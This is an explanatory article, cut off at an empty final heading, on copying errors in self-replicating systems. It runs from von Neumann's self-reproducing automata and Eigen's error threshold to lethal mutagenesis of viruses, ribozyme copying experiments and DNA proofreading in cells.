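# Replication fidelity, error accumulation and quality control in self-copying systems

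## What is copied, and how an error reaches the next generation

A self-copying system builds another system like itself from material in its surroundings. Living cells do this, and so do some programs in a computer's memory. Engineers have also proposed factories whose machines would make and assemble every part of a second factory. No such process copies perfectly. Replication fidelity measures how accurately a system copies itself, and quality control means finding and removing faults.

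Faults matter more in self-copying systems than in ordinary manufacturing because each product goes on to make others. If a machine that cuts gears has a badly cut gear, the fault can recur in some form in every machine descended from it, whereas a badly cut gear in a car spoils only that car.

A system that copies itself needs material from its surroundings. *Theoretical Background*, a chapter of a NASA study of self-replicating machines, opens with a 1955 definition by the mathematician John Kemeny, who pointed out that a living thing makes its like out of the inert matter around it and that nobody should ask more of a machine. How much the surroundings supply varies a great deal. The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse used the word *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything a self-copier needs from outside, which may include energy, tools and finished parts as well as raw material. According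 to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, the physical self-copiers built so far need rather specialised surroundings. A page in a photocopier is an extreme case, because the photocopier does all the copying and the page does not copy itself. In *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, Doubrovinski (2026) proposes testing such cases by removing the object's own machinery and seeing whether the copying stops.

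### Generations, doublings and the odds of a faultless copy

A generation is one step in a line of descent, from a copier to the copy it made. The doubling time is how long the number of working copiers, or their capacity, takes to double. A doubling need not add a generation to every line. Suppose a machine takes a year to build a copy of itself, and both then keep building. After ten years there are 1,024 machines, of which ten are direct copies of the founder, 252 are five generations away from it, and one is ten generations away. When a bacterium divides, it becomes its two daughters, so every doubling adds a generation to every line. Copying errors accumulate with each generation, so a population that keeps using its old machines can grow as fast as one that replaces them, with fewer copying steps behind its average member.

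*The industrial explosion*, a research note from the organisation Forethought, estimates a doubling time of about a year for fully automated robot factories using present physical technology, and suggests that physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the doubling time of humanoid robot output at six months in 2025, from a tiny base, but people run those factories, so this figure is not a rate of self-copying.

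Now take a machine of 1,000 parts, each of which comes out right 99.9% of the time. The error rate u, the chance that one copied unit comes out wrong, is 0.001. The fidelity Q is the chance that a whole copy of L units has no error at all:

Q = (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small.

Here that is 0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or about 0.37. Only 37% of the copies are faultless. Another 37% have exactly one wrong part, 18% have two, and 8% have three or more. The product uL, the average number of errors per copy, governs the result, which is why size is so punishing. With 10,000 parts of the same quality, about one copy in 22,000 is faultless, and getting back to 37% would take parts with a tenth of the error rate. (The formula assumes that errors strike independently. Parts from one worn tool tend to go wrong together, and then somewhat more of the copies escape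 altogether.)

The same arithmetic applies to copying the letters of DNA or RNA. *Conditioning as a route to stereotyped behavior in growing populations* (2026) gives error rates of about one in 10^8 to one in 10^9 per letter for DNA polymerases, the enzymes that copy chromosomes. It gives one in ten to one in a hundred for the cruder copying that may have preceded them, by RNA catalysts or without enzymes. At one error in a hundred, a strand of 100 letters has the same poor chance of being copied perfectly as the thousand-part machine. A bacterium with five million letters and an error rate of one in 10^8 gets a perfect copy about 95% of the time.

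We partly choose what to count as a unit. *Theoretical Background* mentions a robot that "reproduces" just by pushing a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. Its L is 1, and its fidelity is uninformative because somebody else made the rest. Units also differ in how much they matter. The mathematician John von Neumann guessed in 1948 that an error in any one of nearly 30% of the steps in a long computer calculation could ruin the answer.

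A part can also be slightly wrong and still do its job. Its tolerance is how far it can deviate from the specified dimension and still work. For example, a shaft specified at 20 mm, give or take 10 micrometres, works at 20.004 mm. The yield y is the share of finished copies that pass inspection and work. Yield can be well above fidelity, since some errors do no harm. A builder can also catch errors during construction. In von Neumann's earliest design, a machine picks parts out of a "sea" of spares, tests whether each is the kind it needs, and throws the others back. Finding a wrong part at that point wastes a little time, but finding it at the end might mean scrapping the whole machine.

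### A builder, a copier and a description

Von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another as complicated as itself. It seemed that it could not, because a builder needs a complete plan of its product plus the means to carry the plan out. The builder should therefore be more complicated than its product, and each generation should be simpler than the last. Another objection was that a machine containing a description of itself must also contain a description of that description, and so on without end.

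In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1948), von Neumann described a self-copying machine with three working parts. A constructor, A, takes the description of any machine and builds that machine from surrounding parts. A copier, B, duplicates any description it is given. A control unit, C, first has A build the new machine, then has B duplicate the description, and finally inserts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it. When A + B + C is given a description of itself, it produces a second A + B + C that contains the same description and can repeat the process.

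The description avoids the endless regress because it covers A, B and C but not itself. The machine interprets the description once, to build the offspring, and copies it once, without interpreting it, to give the offspring its own description. *From Idea to Reality*, an earlier chapter of the same history, identifies this double use as central to the design. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene five years before the structure of DNA was known. The comparison has held up well, since cells use one set of machinery to translate genes into proteins and another to duplicate the DNA.

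Von Neumann argues in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks completed from his manuscripts, that B should copy a description because copying the machine directly could change it. Inspecting a working machine means sending signals into it, and those signals may set parts of it going while the copier is still examining it, whereas a description stays the same. He also thought it very likely that any direct method would run into logical paradox. He seems to have been too pessimistic about this, because Richard Laing showed in the 1970s that a simple automaton could reproduce by inspecting itself. However, offspring built by Laing's method can inherit what happened to the parent during its life, including damage.

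### Errors in the description and errors in the body

Von Neumann then considered a random change to one element of the system. A change in A, B or C usually prevents reproduction, for example because the control unit no longer starts the copier at the right moment. If the change is in the description, the machine builds what the altered description specifies and passes the alteration on. When the altered passage describes A, B or C, the offspring is generally sterile. But the description may also cover a further device that the machine makes as a by-product. If that passage is altered, the offspring reproduces normally, but it and all its descendants make a different by-product.

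Inheritance through the description is exact because the copier does not interpret what it copies, so it copies wrong symbols as exactly as right ones. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) gives a simple example, a 32-byte program that copies itself with an instruction that moves all 32 bytes verbatim. The opening bytes do the copying. The remaining bytes have no effect on replication and reach the offspring unchanged, whether or not they make sense.

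Damage to the parent's body is not passed on, because the offspring's body is built from the description, which does not record that damage. A mouse with a docked tail has pups with whole tails. Doubrovinski uses this contrast to define the two parts of a self-copier. If a region of the parent is changed at random, the region belongs to the code if the offspring shows what the change was, and to the machine if the offspring carries almost no information about it. Damage that stops the machine altogether also counts as uninherited, because there is no offspring to inherit it.

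Damage can also fall between having no effect and stopping everything, when a machine keeps working but builds differently. Scratched paint on a lathe changes nothing about the lathes it helps to make, but a bent bed puts a taper on every shaft it cuts, including the shafts of the next lathe. An error in the body is heritable only if it changes how that body builds. Doubrovinski's definition does not exclude such cases, because it specifies only what happens for at least half of all possible changes to a region.

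Cells provide real examples. *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, swims with rows of beating hairs called cilia. *Origins of cellular geometry* (Marshall, 2011) describes how Beisson and Sonneborn produced cells with a reversed row and found that their descendants inherited it without any change in their genes. This happens because the cell assembles the base of each new cilium at a fixed angle to an existing one, so a reversed row grows in reverse, and each daughter receives half of it when the cell divides. The amoeba *Difflugia* has a ring of teeth around the mouth of its shell. A daughter grows its teeth in the gaps between its mother's, and when Jennings broke off some of a mother's teeth, the daughter also had fewer.

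These striking cases are probably not typical. In *Stentor*, a large trumpet-shaped relative of *Paramecium*, the cell quickly corrects the great majority of surgical alterations. Cells with an unusual number of ciliary rows are an intermediate case. Their offspring resemble them, but the average number returns to normal over about a hundred generations. A body error is therefore inherited only if the old structure guides the new one, and even then the error may shrink a little at each step. The fraction of the error that reappears in the next copier is the error feedback, which is a critical quantity for machine tools.

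### Wrong letters and thick shafts

Copying a DNA letter means choosing one of four possible letters. A small disturbance during the choice, such as an atom slightly out of place, either makes no difference or results in a wrong letter, so errors of this kind are discrete. A shaft that should measure 20 mm but comes out 4 micrometres too thick has a continuous error, which could have been any size. No physical boundary separates acceptable sizes from unacceptable ones, so the designer has to set a tolerance.

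Von Neumann drew the distinction for computers. An analogue machine, which represents numbers by currents or by the angles of turning disks, always produces the product of two numbers plus some noise. A digital machine's components may be no better made, but its multiplication is exact as long as each component stays within its tolerance limits, apart from a small error when a long answer is rounded to fit the machine. Precision is also easier to increase in a digital machine. Von Neumann judged one part in 10^5 very difficult for the analogue devices of his day and one part in 10^6 impossible. A digital machine needed only about a fifth more equipment to make that step, from five decimal places to six.

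Norton (2026), in *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, built a version of von Neumann's constructor inside a network of simple units, each of which switches on when a whole-number sum reaches a threshold. Whole numbers are at least one apart, so a threshold midway between two consecutive ones tolerates any disturbance to the sum smaller than one half. The constructor therefore rebuilds itself bit for bit in every generation, whereas a network that copied itself only approximately would lose information each time.

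A drawback of discrete copying is that a wrong letter is as well formed as a right one, and the next round copies it just as faithfully, so inspecting the letter alone can't reveal the error. By contrast, a dimension that gradually increases gives some warning that a good gauge can detect.

A self-copying factory would copy both digital files and physical parts. Its drawings and programs would be files, which can preserve a dimension of 20.000 mm unaltered through a thousand generations. The length a machine actually cuts for that dimension depends on its own screws, slides and scales, which came from the previous machine.

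### Three fates of an error

A machine does not pass on an error that affects neither its description nor the way its body builds copies. Any other error has one of three outcomes.

A faulty copy may be scrapped because an inspector rejects it, or it may fail to work, as von Neumann's sterile offspring do without any inspector. Either way, the error isn't passed on, but yield falls because material, energy and machine time went into a copy that will never build anything.

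A copy may instead pass the error on unchanged, as with the altered by-product or the reversed row of cilia. One such error may do little harm, but each generation can add others. The chemist Manfred Eigen found a formula for the error rate above which faultless copies can no longer outbreed faulty ones.

An error may also make the next copier less accurate. The error rate u is then no longer constant, and a forecast that uses the founder's value will underestimate the error rate of its descendants. If the shaft that is 4 micrometres too thick sits in the spindle of a grinding machine, it may do no harm, or it may make the spindle run slightly out of true, so that the shafts ground for the next machine vary more than they should. How many generations can pass before someone has to recalibrate depends on how much of that extra variation carries over. Von Neumann's list of mutations does not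 include this case, because an element in his scheme either does its job or does not. He had planned continuous and probabilistic models to follow the cellular design, but he is not known to have completed any work on either before he died in 1957.

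## The error threshold: how much information can be copied without being lost

Every round of copying turns some correct copies into faulty ones, so the correct version has to multiply fast enough to make up for the loss. In 1971 Eigen worked out how fast that is, and showed that this limits how long a message can be if selection is to preserve it. He was thinking of the first self-copying molecules on the early Earth, but the argument applies to any copier.

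### Eigen's condition, step by step

Take a population of n correct copiers and m faulty ones. In each round a faulty copier leaves one copy in its place and a correct copier leaves s copies, where s is its superiority. A fraction Q of those s copies is correct, and the rest join the faulty group. Assume that all faulty versions multiply equally fast, and that no error ever turns a faulty version back into the correct one. After one round the numbers are

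correct: sQn

faulty: m + s(1 − Q)n

The faulty group never shrinks. The correct group grows if sQ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below, so the correct version persists only if

sQ > 1.

Only the ratio of the two rates matters. If everything multiplied ten times as fast, both numbers would be ten times as large and the shares would be the same. Putting in Q ≈ e^(−uL) and taking logarithms gives uL < ln s, so the longest message that selection can sustain is about

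L = ln(s)/u.

With one error in a hundred units (u = 0.01) and a correct version that multiplies twice as fast as its mutants (s = 2), the limit on message length is about 69 units. With one error in 10,000, it is about 6,900. Raising s helps less than reducing the error rate, because the limit grows only with the logarithm of s. At u = 0.01, raising s from 2 to 1,000 increases the limit from 69 units to about 690, which a tenfold cut in the error rate would also achieve.

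The correct version becomes scarce well before the limit. Its share of the population, x, is steady when the whole population grows as fast as the correct group, which happens at x = (sQ − 1)/(s − 1). With u = 0.01 and s = 2, that share is 81% for a message of 10 units, 21% for 50 and 9% for 60. Eigen and his collaborator Peter Schuster used the term quasispecies for such a population, in which a cloud of mutants surrounds a best sequence that may itself be rare. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) compares the change to mountains sloping down to a plain, although the usual terms, "error threshold" and "error catastrophe", suggest a cliff. At 100 units, beyond the limit, sQ is 0.73, and once correct copies are rare, their number relative to the faulty ones falls by about 27% a round.

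Schuster, in *Evolution on “realistic” fitness landscapes*, checked what happens when errors can also restore the correct version. For sequences of 50 binary digits and s = 10, the simple formula puts the threshold at an error rate of 4.5% per digit. In the full calculation, the mix of sequences changes sharply at almost the same rate. Above it, all 2^50 possible sequences become equally common, so the correct one still exists in principle, but only as about one in 10^15. No real population is large enough to contain them all. Schuster (2011), in *Lethal Mutagenesis, Error Thresholds, and the Fight Against Viruses*, explains that a finite population beyond the threshold drifts at random among the possible sequences and eventually bears no relation to its ancestors.

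Errors lower a population's average rate of multiplication even below the threshold. Geneticists call the fractional reduction the mutational load. In Eigen's model the population grows by a factor of sQ per round, compared with s if copying were error-free, so the load is 1 − Q, or about 1 − e^(−uL). The load does not depend on s because a milder fault slows each carrier's multiplication less but lets more carriers survive. An average of 0.1 errors per copy lowers the growth factor by about 10%, however harmful the errors are. At 0.69 errors per copy the load is one half, which cancels the correct sequence's entire advantage when s = 2.

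### Eigen's paradox

Copying without protein enzymes makes at least about one error per hundred letters, which limits a genome to roughly 100 letters. Mathis and Smith (2025), in *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs*, point out that this is much shorter than the smallest known gene for an error-correcting enzyme. A modest protein of 300 amino acids needs a gene of 900 letters. At one error per hundred letters, about one copy in 8,500 of that gene would have no errors, so its carriers would have to multiply about 8,500 times as fast as the mutants to persist. Accurate copying therefore needs enzymes whose genes are too long to survive inaccurate copying, a circular problem known as Eigen's paradox.

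If half of all copying errors are harmless, the limit for a working message doubles from 69 letters to about 139, because only harmful errors count toward it. Bull and colleagues describe a study by Kun and colleagues of how well real RNA enzymes tolerate mutations, which concluded that a primitive RNA organism could have had a substantially larger genome than previously thought.

The chemistry may also have helped. A wrong letter at the growing end of a strand tends to stall the next addition, so faulty copies finish late or not at all. This leaves fewer finished copies, but they are more accurate than expected from the error rate per letter. Early copiers could also have improved in small steps, with each gain in accuracy allowing a slightly longer and better copier.

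Eigen and Schuster proposed splitting the message among several molecules. Five molecules of 60 letters are each under the 69-letter limit and together hold 300 letters. Without a link between them, the fastest-replicating molecule would crowd out the others, so in their scheme, the hypercycle, each molecule helps to copy the next in a ring. The scheme is vulnerable to parasites, mutants that the others copy but that copy nothing themselves. Later models limit parasites by enclosing the molecules in compartments or by letting each one interact only with its neighbours. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* includes a simulation of the second kind, in which cooperating copiers on a grid survive alongside parasites up to a finite error threshold.

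Mathis and Smith judged in 2025 that these solutions had worked in models but that nobody had yet demonstrated one in a self-replicating population. The nearest laboratory result may be the cooperative networks that *Biomathematical enzyme kinetics model of prebiotic autocatalytic RNA networks* mentions, in which three kinds of RNA helped assemble one another and grew strongly together. However, those molecules joined ready-made fragments rather than copying a sequence letter by letter, which is the step the threshold limits.

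### When there is no sharp threshold

A fitness landscape assigns a rate of multiplication to every possible sequence. Eigen's formula assumes a landscape with a single peak, where one sequence is best and all others are equally inferior. This is a strange assumption, because it means that once a copy has one error, further errors don't slow its multiplication, so selection no longer preserves its other letters.

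Suppose instead that every wrong letter slows multiplication by a further 10%, and that u is 0.001. At each position, copying makes one correct letter in a thousand wrong per round, and selection removes about a tenth of the wrong letters already there. The two balance when about 1% of the population has the wrong letter at that position, regardless of the message's length. With 1,000 letters, the average individual has ten errors and only one in about 22,000 is perfect. Each letter is still right in 99% of individuals, so the population retains the whole message even though almost no individual does. With 10,000 letters, no realistic population would contain a perfect copy, but each letter would still be right in 99% of individuals.

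Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017), in *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model*, warn against reading ln(s)/u as a general law, because it has a rigorous proof only for the single-peak landscape and some landscapes have no threshold at all. Semenov, Bratus and Novozhilov (2014), in *On the behavior of the leading eigenvalue of Eigen’s evolutionary matrices*, had conjectured a replacement for any landscape, which depends on the average fitness of all possible sequences relative to the fitness of the best. They checked it numerically but did not prove it. On some landscapes, the critical error rate it gives does not fall in proportion as the message gets longer.

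Schuster also found error thresholds on computed landscapes with one best sequence and random variation in fitness among the rest, so threshold-like behaviour isn't just an artefact of the single peak. He considers these landscapes closer to what biologists know of real molecules. On some of them, one dominant sequence also abruptly replaced another at error rates below the threshold. On others, a cluster of about four closely related fit sequences, which mutation kept converting into one another, stayed dominant up to the threshold.

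Bull and colleagues explain that, at high error rates, a sequence that multiplies quickly but has few harmless mutations can lose to a slower one with many. This is called "survival of the flattest" because the winner sits on a broad plateau of the fitness landscape and the loser on a narrow peak. They add that if errors can restore the correct version, even rarely, it never quite disappears, so strictly speaking there is no threshold. When such reversals are very rare, the difference is small in practice.

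### Small populations and Muller's ratchet

The calculations so far assume an infinite population. In a small population, the fittest class can disappear by chance even when the error rate is low enough for selection to preserve it in a large one.

In the earlier example of a 1,000-letter message, where each error lowers fitness by 10%, a population of a million contains about 45 perfect individuals, but a population of 10,000 would contain fewer than one on average, so the perfect class soon dies out by chance. If nothing restores it, the best individuals left have one error, and in time chance removes them as well. The geneticist Hermann Muller described this process, which is called Muller's ratchet because each loss is irreversible. Above an error threshold, selection also drives out the best type, so the loss is much faster.

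Recombination, the exchange of segments between two copies, can reverse the ratchet by assembling a good copy from two that are damaged in different places. But near the threshold almost every potential partner is a mutant, and Bull and colleagues report that recombination can then break up good sequences and cause the collapse at a lower error rate.

Population size can matter more than the error rate. When mutations are so rare that each one spreads or disappears before the next arrives, the population is nearly uniform rather than a cloud of mutants. It shifts from one type to another over time, and the smaller it is, the less able selection is to keep it on the better types.

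### Losing the best version and losing the whole population

The error threshold concerns competition between versions, so it does not by itself determine whether the population survives. A population dies out when it crosses the extinction threshold, the point beyond which each parent leaves, on average, fewer than one working offspring.

An example using the numbers from Bull and colleagues' graphs shows the difference. The fast type leaves three offspring and the slow type two, but mutation spoils the fast type's offspring twice as often. If it spoils a fraction μ of the slow type's offspring, the slow type leaves 2(1 − μ) true copies of itself and the fast type leaves 3(1 − 2μ). At μ = 0.25 both leave 1.5. Above that, the fast type disappears, but the population keeps growing as long as μ is below 0.5. When μ exceeds 0.5, the slow type leaves fewer than one true copy of itself and the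 population dies out.

Extinction can also come before the error threshold. If the slow type left only 1.1 offspring, it would not overtake the fast type until μ reached 0.39. But the fast type leaves fewer than one true copy once μ passes one third, and the slow type stops replacing itself at a much lower μ, so the population dies out without crossing an error threshold. If all mutants die without reproducing, none can take over, and the population can collapse only by extinction. Schuster (2011) describes a calculation by Tejero and colleagues that fits this pattern. A rising mutation rate took the population through an error threshold and later to extinction when the genome had few lethal positions, but straight to extinction when it had many.

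For viruses, Bull worked out the extinction condition with Sanjuán and Wilke in *Theory of lethal mutagenesis for viruses* (2007). If an infected cell would produce R infectious offspring without harmful mutations, and copying adds an average of U harmful mutations per genome, the population dies out when

R e^(−U) < 1, that is, when U > ln R.

The factor e^(−U) is the fraction of growth that remains after the mutational load. The formula has the same form as Eigen's, but with R in place of s, so the limit depends on how many offspring the correct version produces beyond those needed to replace itself, rather than on how much better it is than its mutants. The load grows with length even on a landscape with no error threshold, so length is still limited there, to about ln(R)/u if every error does some harm.

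A virus that produces 1,000 offspring could tolerate about 6.9 harmful mutations per copy. *Lethal Mutagenesis in Viruses and Bacteria* simulated how mutations destabilise a cell's proteins, and found that extinction occurred near seven mutations per genome copy for RNA viruses and about half that for organisms with DNA. *Lethal mutagenesis and evolutionary epidemiology* gives a formula for the case where only lethal mutations matter, in which the critical mutation rate is the growth rate of the fittest type divided by the share of mutations that are lethal. A virus might also evolve a genome that tolerates mutations better. *Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?* (O'Dea, Keller and Wilke, 2010) found that a higher mutation rate can favour such genomes, but that they are unlikely to greatly raise the rate needed for certain extinction.

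### Drugs that make viruses miscopy

Some antiviral drugs work at least partly by raising the virus's error rate, an approach called lethal mutagenesis. Ribavirin, the classic example, resembles a normal RNA letter closely enough for the virus to build it into new strands. When the virus next copies such a strand, ribavirin can pair with either of two letters, which causes mutations.

In a 2001 experiment, Crotty and colleagues grew poliovirus in cells with different doses of ribavirin, then counted the mutations in the new genomes and measured how infectious those genomes were. The poliovirus genome is about 7,400 letters long. Without the drug, each genome had about two mutations after several rounds of copying. A high dose raised that number to 15 and cut infectivity by more than 99%.

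A loss of that size does not require a threshold, although the experimenters described it as an error catastrophe. If each of the 13 or so extra mutations independently had a 40% chance of killing the genome, fewer than 1% of genomes would still be infectious, and infectivity would have fallen smoothly as the mutations accumulated. *Lethal Mutagenesis of Poliovirus Mediated by a Mutagenic Pyrimidine Analogue* supports this reading. With a different mutagen, the logarithm of the loss in infectious virus rose linearly with the number of drug molecules in the genome, so each additional molecule reduced the amount of infectious virus by the same proportion.

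A fall in infectivity also doesn't show whether the virus has been replaced by a less fit version that tolerates mutation better, which is what an error catastrophe means. In 2005 Bull and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated one experimentally. The poliovirus results are evidence that mutation can drive a virus towards extinction. Schuster would use "lethal mutagenesis" for both extinction and error catastrophe, on the grounds that a real virus past its error threshold would very probably die out anyway. This is reasonable for a doctor, who only needs the virus gone, but using one term for both obscures the question of whether the threshold exists.

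It is uncertain whether mutation explains ribavirin's effect in patients. *Lethal Mutagenesis of RNA Viruses and Approved Drugs with Antiviral Mutagenic Activity* lists several other actions of the drug, such as blocking an enzyme that cells need to make one of the RNA letters and altering the patient's immune response. The case for mutation is stronger for poliovirus. According to virology.ws' *Pushing viruses over the error threshold*, a single change in the copying enzyme makes the virus resistant to ribavirin, and the altered enzyme makes fewer errors even without the drug.

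Coronaviruses are harder to attack this way because they have an enzyme that removes wrong letters during copying. When researchers disabled it in the SARS virus, the mutagen fluorouracil caused 16 times as many mutations as in the intact virus. Molnupiravir, a drug for covid-19, largely escapes this enzyme. Like ribavirin, it enters the new RNA and then pairs with either of two letters. The manufacturer's main trial tested it in unvaccinated adults at high risk. Within 29 days, 6.8% of the 709 people assigned to the drug had been hospitalized or had died, compared with 9.7% of the 699 assigned to a placebo.

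The trial measured illness, so it did not test either threshold. Genome databases are more informative. In 2023 Sanderson and colleagues found coronavirus genomes with bursts of the mutations that molnupiravir typically causes, mostly from countries that used the drug widely. A few of these mutated viruses had spread to other people. So in at least some patients, the drug raised the error rate without driving the virus to extinction.

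### RNA enzymes that copy RNA

Bull and colleagues thought that RNA molecules evolving in a test tube offered the best hope of demonstrating an error threshold. An experimenter can keep copying such molecules whether or not they still work, so information can be lost without the population dying out.

Papastavrou, Horning and Joyce (2024), in *RNA-catalyzed evolution of catalytic RNA*, did nearly this. They used one ribozyme, an RNA molecule that acts as an enzyme, to copy another, the hammerhead, which is a small ribozyme that cuts RNA. In each of eight rounds, the copier made a complementary strand of the hammerhead and then copied that strand back into new hammerheads, 27 letters each way. A strand tethered the new hammerheads to magnetic beads. Those that cut it floated free, and protein enzymes multiplied them for the next round.

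The team ran two lines in parallel with different copiers. Over a full cycle of copying and copying back, the older copier got 81.4% of letters right and the newer one 89.1%. With the older copier, more than half of the molecules had at least five mutations by the third round. By the eighth, the population's cutting activity was barely detectable, and any two molecules differed at about half of their positions. With the newer copier, the activity lasted through all eight rounds, and the average molecule ended with fewer than five mutations. New variants also arose and spread. They cut somewhat less well than the original but were much easier to copy, making them three to eight times as fit overall.

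Only ten of the 27 copied letters are completely intolerant of change. If only those count, the hammerhead needed a superiority of about 3 at 89.1% accuracy and about 8 at 81.4%, and its true superiority could easily lie between 3 and 8. If all 27 letters had to be correct, both lines should have failed, because only 4% of copies are faultless at the higher accuracy and 0.4% at the lower, which would require superiorities of more than 20 and more than 250. Selection was also imperfect. Some inactive molecules came off the beads without cutting anything, which helped the older copier's population survive without its function.

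This is the clearest experimental case of a population persisting while its information is lost. It shows that accuracy decided the outcome, and that the limit for this molecule probably lies between the accuracies of the two copiers. Because the experiment tested only two accuracies, it can't show whether the change is sharp. The copiers also needed different concentrations of magnesium, so accuracy was not the only difference.

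The experimenters supplied the copier, so it did not evolve in these rounds. It has 182 letters, and Papastavrou and colleagues estimate that it would need to be copied with 97% to 98% accuracy to evolve, assuming strong selection and a good tolerance of mutations.

A shorter copier needs less accuracy. Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, searched pools of random RNA and found a ribozyme that they evolved further and trimmed to only 45 letters. The ribozyme, QT45, works in partly frozen salt water and adds letters three at a time. With all 64 possible triplets available, it made its own complementary strand with 94.1% of letters right, and about 11% of the finished strands were perfect. In a separate reaction it made a copy of itself from that complement, and 43% of those copies were perfect. The second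 figure overstates its accuracy, because the mixture held only the triplets the sequence needed, plus one ready-made piece of six letters, which left fewer chances for error.

To see whether QT45 could sustain itself by selection, Gianni and colleagues measured how well nearly all of its single and double mutants worked and put the results into a quasispecies model. In the model, working variants made up less than 0.5% of the population at the accuracies they had observed, 92.6% and 94.1%. At 97.4%, which another ribozyme has achieved under different conditions, they made up about 12%. These figures are predictions, since QT45 has not yet gone through repeated generations of copying itself.

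QT45 is much further from the extinction threshold. Its self-copying reaction had a yield of 0.17% after 72 days. Given the concentrations in the mixture, that is roughly one new copy for every 6,000 ribozymes present. In QT45's standard reaction mixture, half of the ribozymes break down in about 117 days.

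## How cells reach low error rates, and what it costs them

RNA enzymes that copy RNA still get several letters in every hundred wrong. A bacterium copying its DNA gets about one in three billion wrong, although no single step is nearly that accurate. Each new letter goes through three checks in turn, and an error becomes permanent only if it gets past all of them. The chance of that is the product of its chances of getting past each check.

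### Three checks on one letter

DNA has two strands, with A opposite T and G opposite C. To copy it, a cell separates the strands and builds a new partner on each. The polymerase moves along an old strand and adds letters one at a time to the growing end of the new one. Each letter arrives with three phosphate groups and loses two as it joins the strand. This releases energy, which makes the step hard to reverse.

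The polymerase selects letters by the shape of the pair they form, which is nearly the same for all correct pairs. *Fidelity of DNA replication* (Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk, 2018) describes how this works in a well-studied viral polymerase. When a letter arrives, a part of the enzyme called the fingers swings through about 60 degrees and closes a tight pocket around the new pair. The atoms of a correct pair line up for the reaction, but a wrong pair fits badly and reacts slowly, so the letter usually drifts off before joining the strand. Polymerases still attach a wrong letter about once in every 10,000 to 100,000.

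Most polymerases that copy whole genomes also have an exonuclease, a separate active site that cuts off the last letter of the new strand. It lies 3 to 4 nanometres from the site that adds letters, and the end of the new strand can reach it only after three or four letters separate from the old strand. A mismatched end separates more easily than a matched one. The polymerase is also slow to add another letter after a mismatch, which gives the end more time to move across. After the cut, the strand moves back and the polymerase replaces the missing letter. This lowers the error rate by a further factor of 100 to 1,000. For one human polymerase, *Significant contribution of the 3′→5′ exonuclease activity* reports a factor of 100 to 10,000. That enzyme cuts out all mismatches at similar speeds, so the factor varies because some kinds of mismatch delay the next addition longer than others.

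Mismatch repair works on newly copied DNA behind the polymerase. Its proteins find a mismatched pair, cut the new strand nearby and remove the stretch from the cut past the error. A polymerase then fills the gap. In bacteria, this removes about 99% of the errors the polymerase leaves.

Multiplying the three factors gives an error rate between one in 100 million and one in 10 billion letters. Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk give the same range for cells as a whole. *Saccharomyces cerevisiae as a Model System for Eukaryotic Cell Biology* puts the final rate per cell division at one in 3 billion for yeast and one in 10 billion for humans.

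Tanneur, Dervyn and colleagues (2025), in *The mutational landscape of Bacillus subtilis conditional hypermutators*, measured the error rate after each stage in a living bacterium. They built strains in which they could disable the exonuclease, mismatch repair or both. Every day they picked one colony at random to start the next, which gives selection little chance to remove mutations. They sequenced the genomes after hundreds of generations.

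| Checks at work | Errors per billion letters | Errors per genome copy |
|---|---|---|
| Polymerase selection only | 570 | 2.4 |
| Selection and exonuclease | 17 | 0.07 |
| Selection, exonuclease and mismatch repair | 0.2 to 0.3 | about 0.001 |

The last row comes from two closely related strains, because the team's own normal strain gained only one such mutation in 3,790 generations. In these cells, the exonuclease reduced errors about 34-fold and mismatch repair reduced them 50- to 80-fold. The polymerase alone made about one error per 1.8 million letters, much better than the general estimate. The polymerase of *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, has a similar rate of about one per million. Bacterial polymerases therefore seem to choose the correct letter more reliably than most, and to leave fewer errors for the exonuclease to remove.

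Microbes make far fewer errors than the error threshold allows. *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing* reports about 0.003 to 0.004 mutations per genome copy in bacteria, fungi and the viruses that infect bacteria, almost regardless of genome length. At that rate, at least 99.6% of copies have no error, and the correct version would need a superiority of only about 1.004 to persist.

Yeast that lack two checks on copying errors, mismatch repair and the exonuclease of a main copying polymerase, normally die out, but *Mutator Suppression and Escape from Replication Error–Induced Extinction in Yeast* describes mutants that survive. All four of Tanneur and colleagues' bacterial lines that lacked both checks also survived, but their error rates soon fell, in one line about 50-fold. Most of the lines whose rates fell had new mutations in the inserted genes that had been disabling the checks,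 so selection was already restoring accuracy.

### Telling the new strand from the old

A mismatch shows that one of two paired letters is wrong, but not which one. The exonuclease avoids this problem because it cuts only the growing end, which is always new. Mismatch repair works behind the polymerase, where both strands are complete. If it replaced the letter on a random strand, it would correct the error half the time and make it permanent the other half, so the error rate would fall by a factor of two rather than a hundred.

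*E. coli* uses a chemical tag to tell the old DNA strand from the new one. An enzyme called Dam attaches a methyl group to the A in each GATC sequence. Dam takes a few minutes to reach newly made DNA, so just after copying, only the old strand is tagged. The protein MutS detects the mismatch, MutL coordinates the next steps, and MutH cuts the untagged strand at a nearby GATC.

Repair must also happen before both strands carry the tag, because MutH cannot cut after that. Enrico Bena, Ollion and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time monitoring of replication errors’ fate*, attached a fluorescent label to MutL and filmed what happened to more than 20,000 errors. A bright spot appeared at each error that the repair proteins had detected. When repair worked, the spot vanished after about 40 seconds on average. About 1% of the spots lasted much longer, typically until the next round of copying, and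 their number matched the known mutation rate. These long-lived spots were more common in cells with an extra copy of the gene for Dam, which should shorten the time available for repair, and in cells with a shortage of MutH. Many mutations in healthy *E. coli* therefore come from errors that the repair proteins found but did not fix in time.

Most organisms have neither MutH nor this kind of tagging. According to Tanneur and colleagues, it is still unclear what directs repair to the new strand in most bacteria and in all eukaryotes, which include yeast, plants and animals. One candidate is the breaks that copying leaves in the new strand.

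### When one check leaves too much for the next

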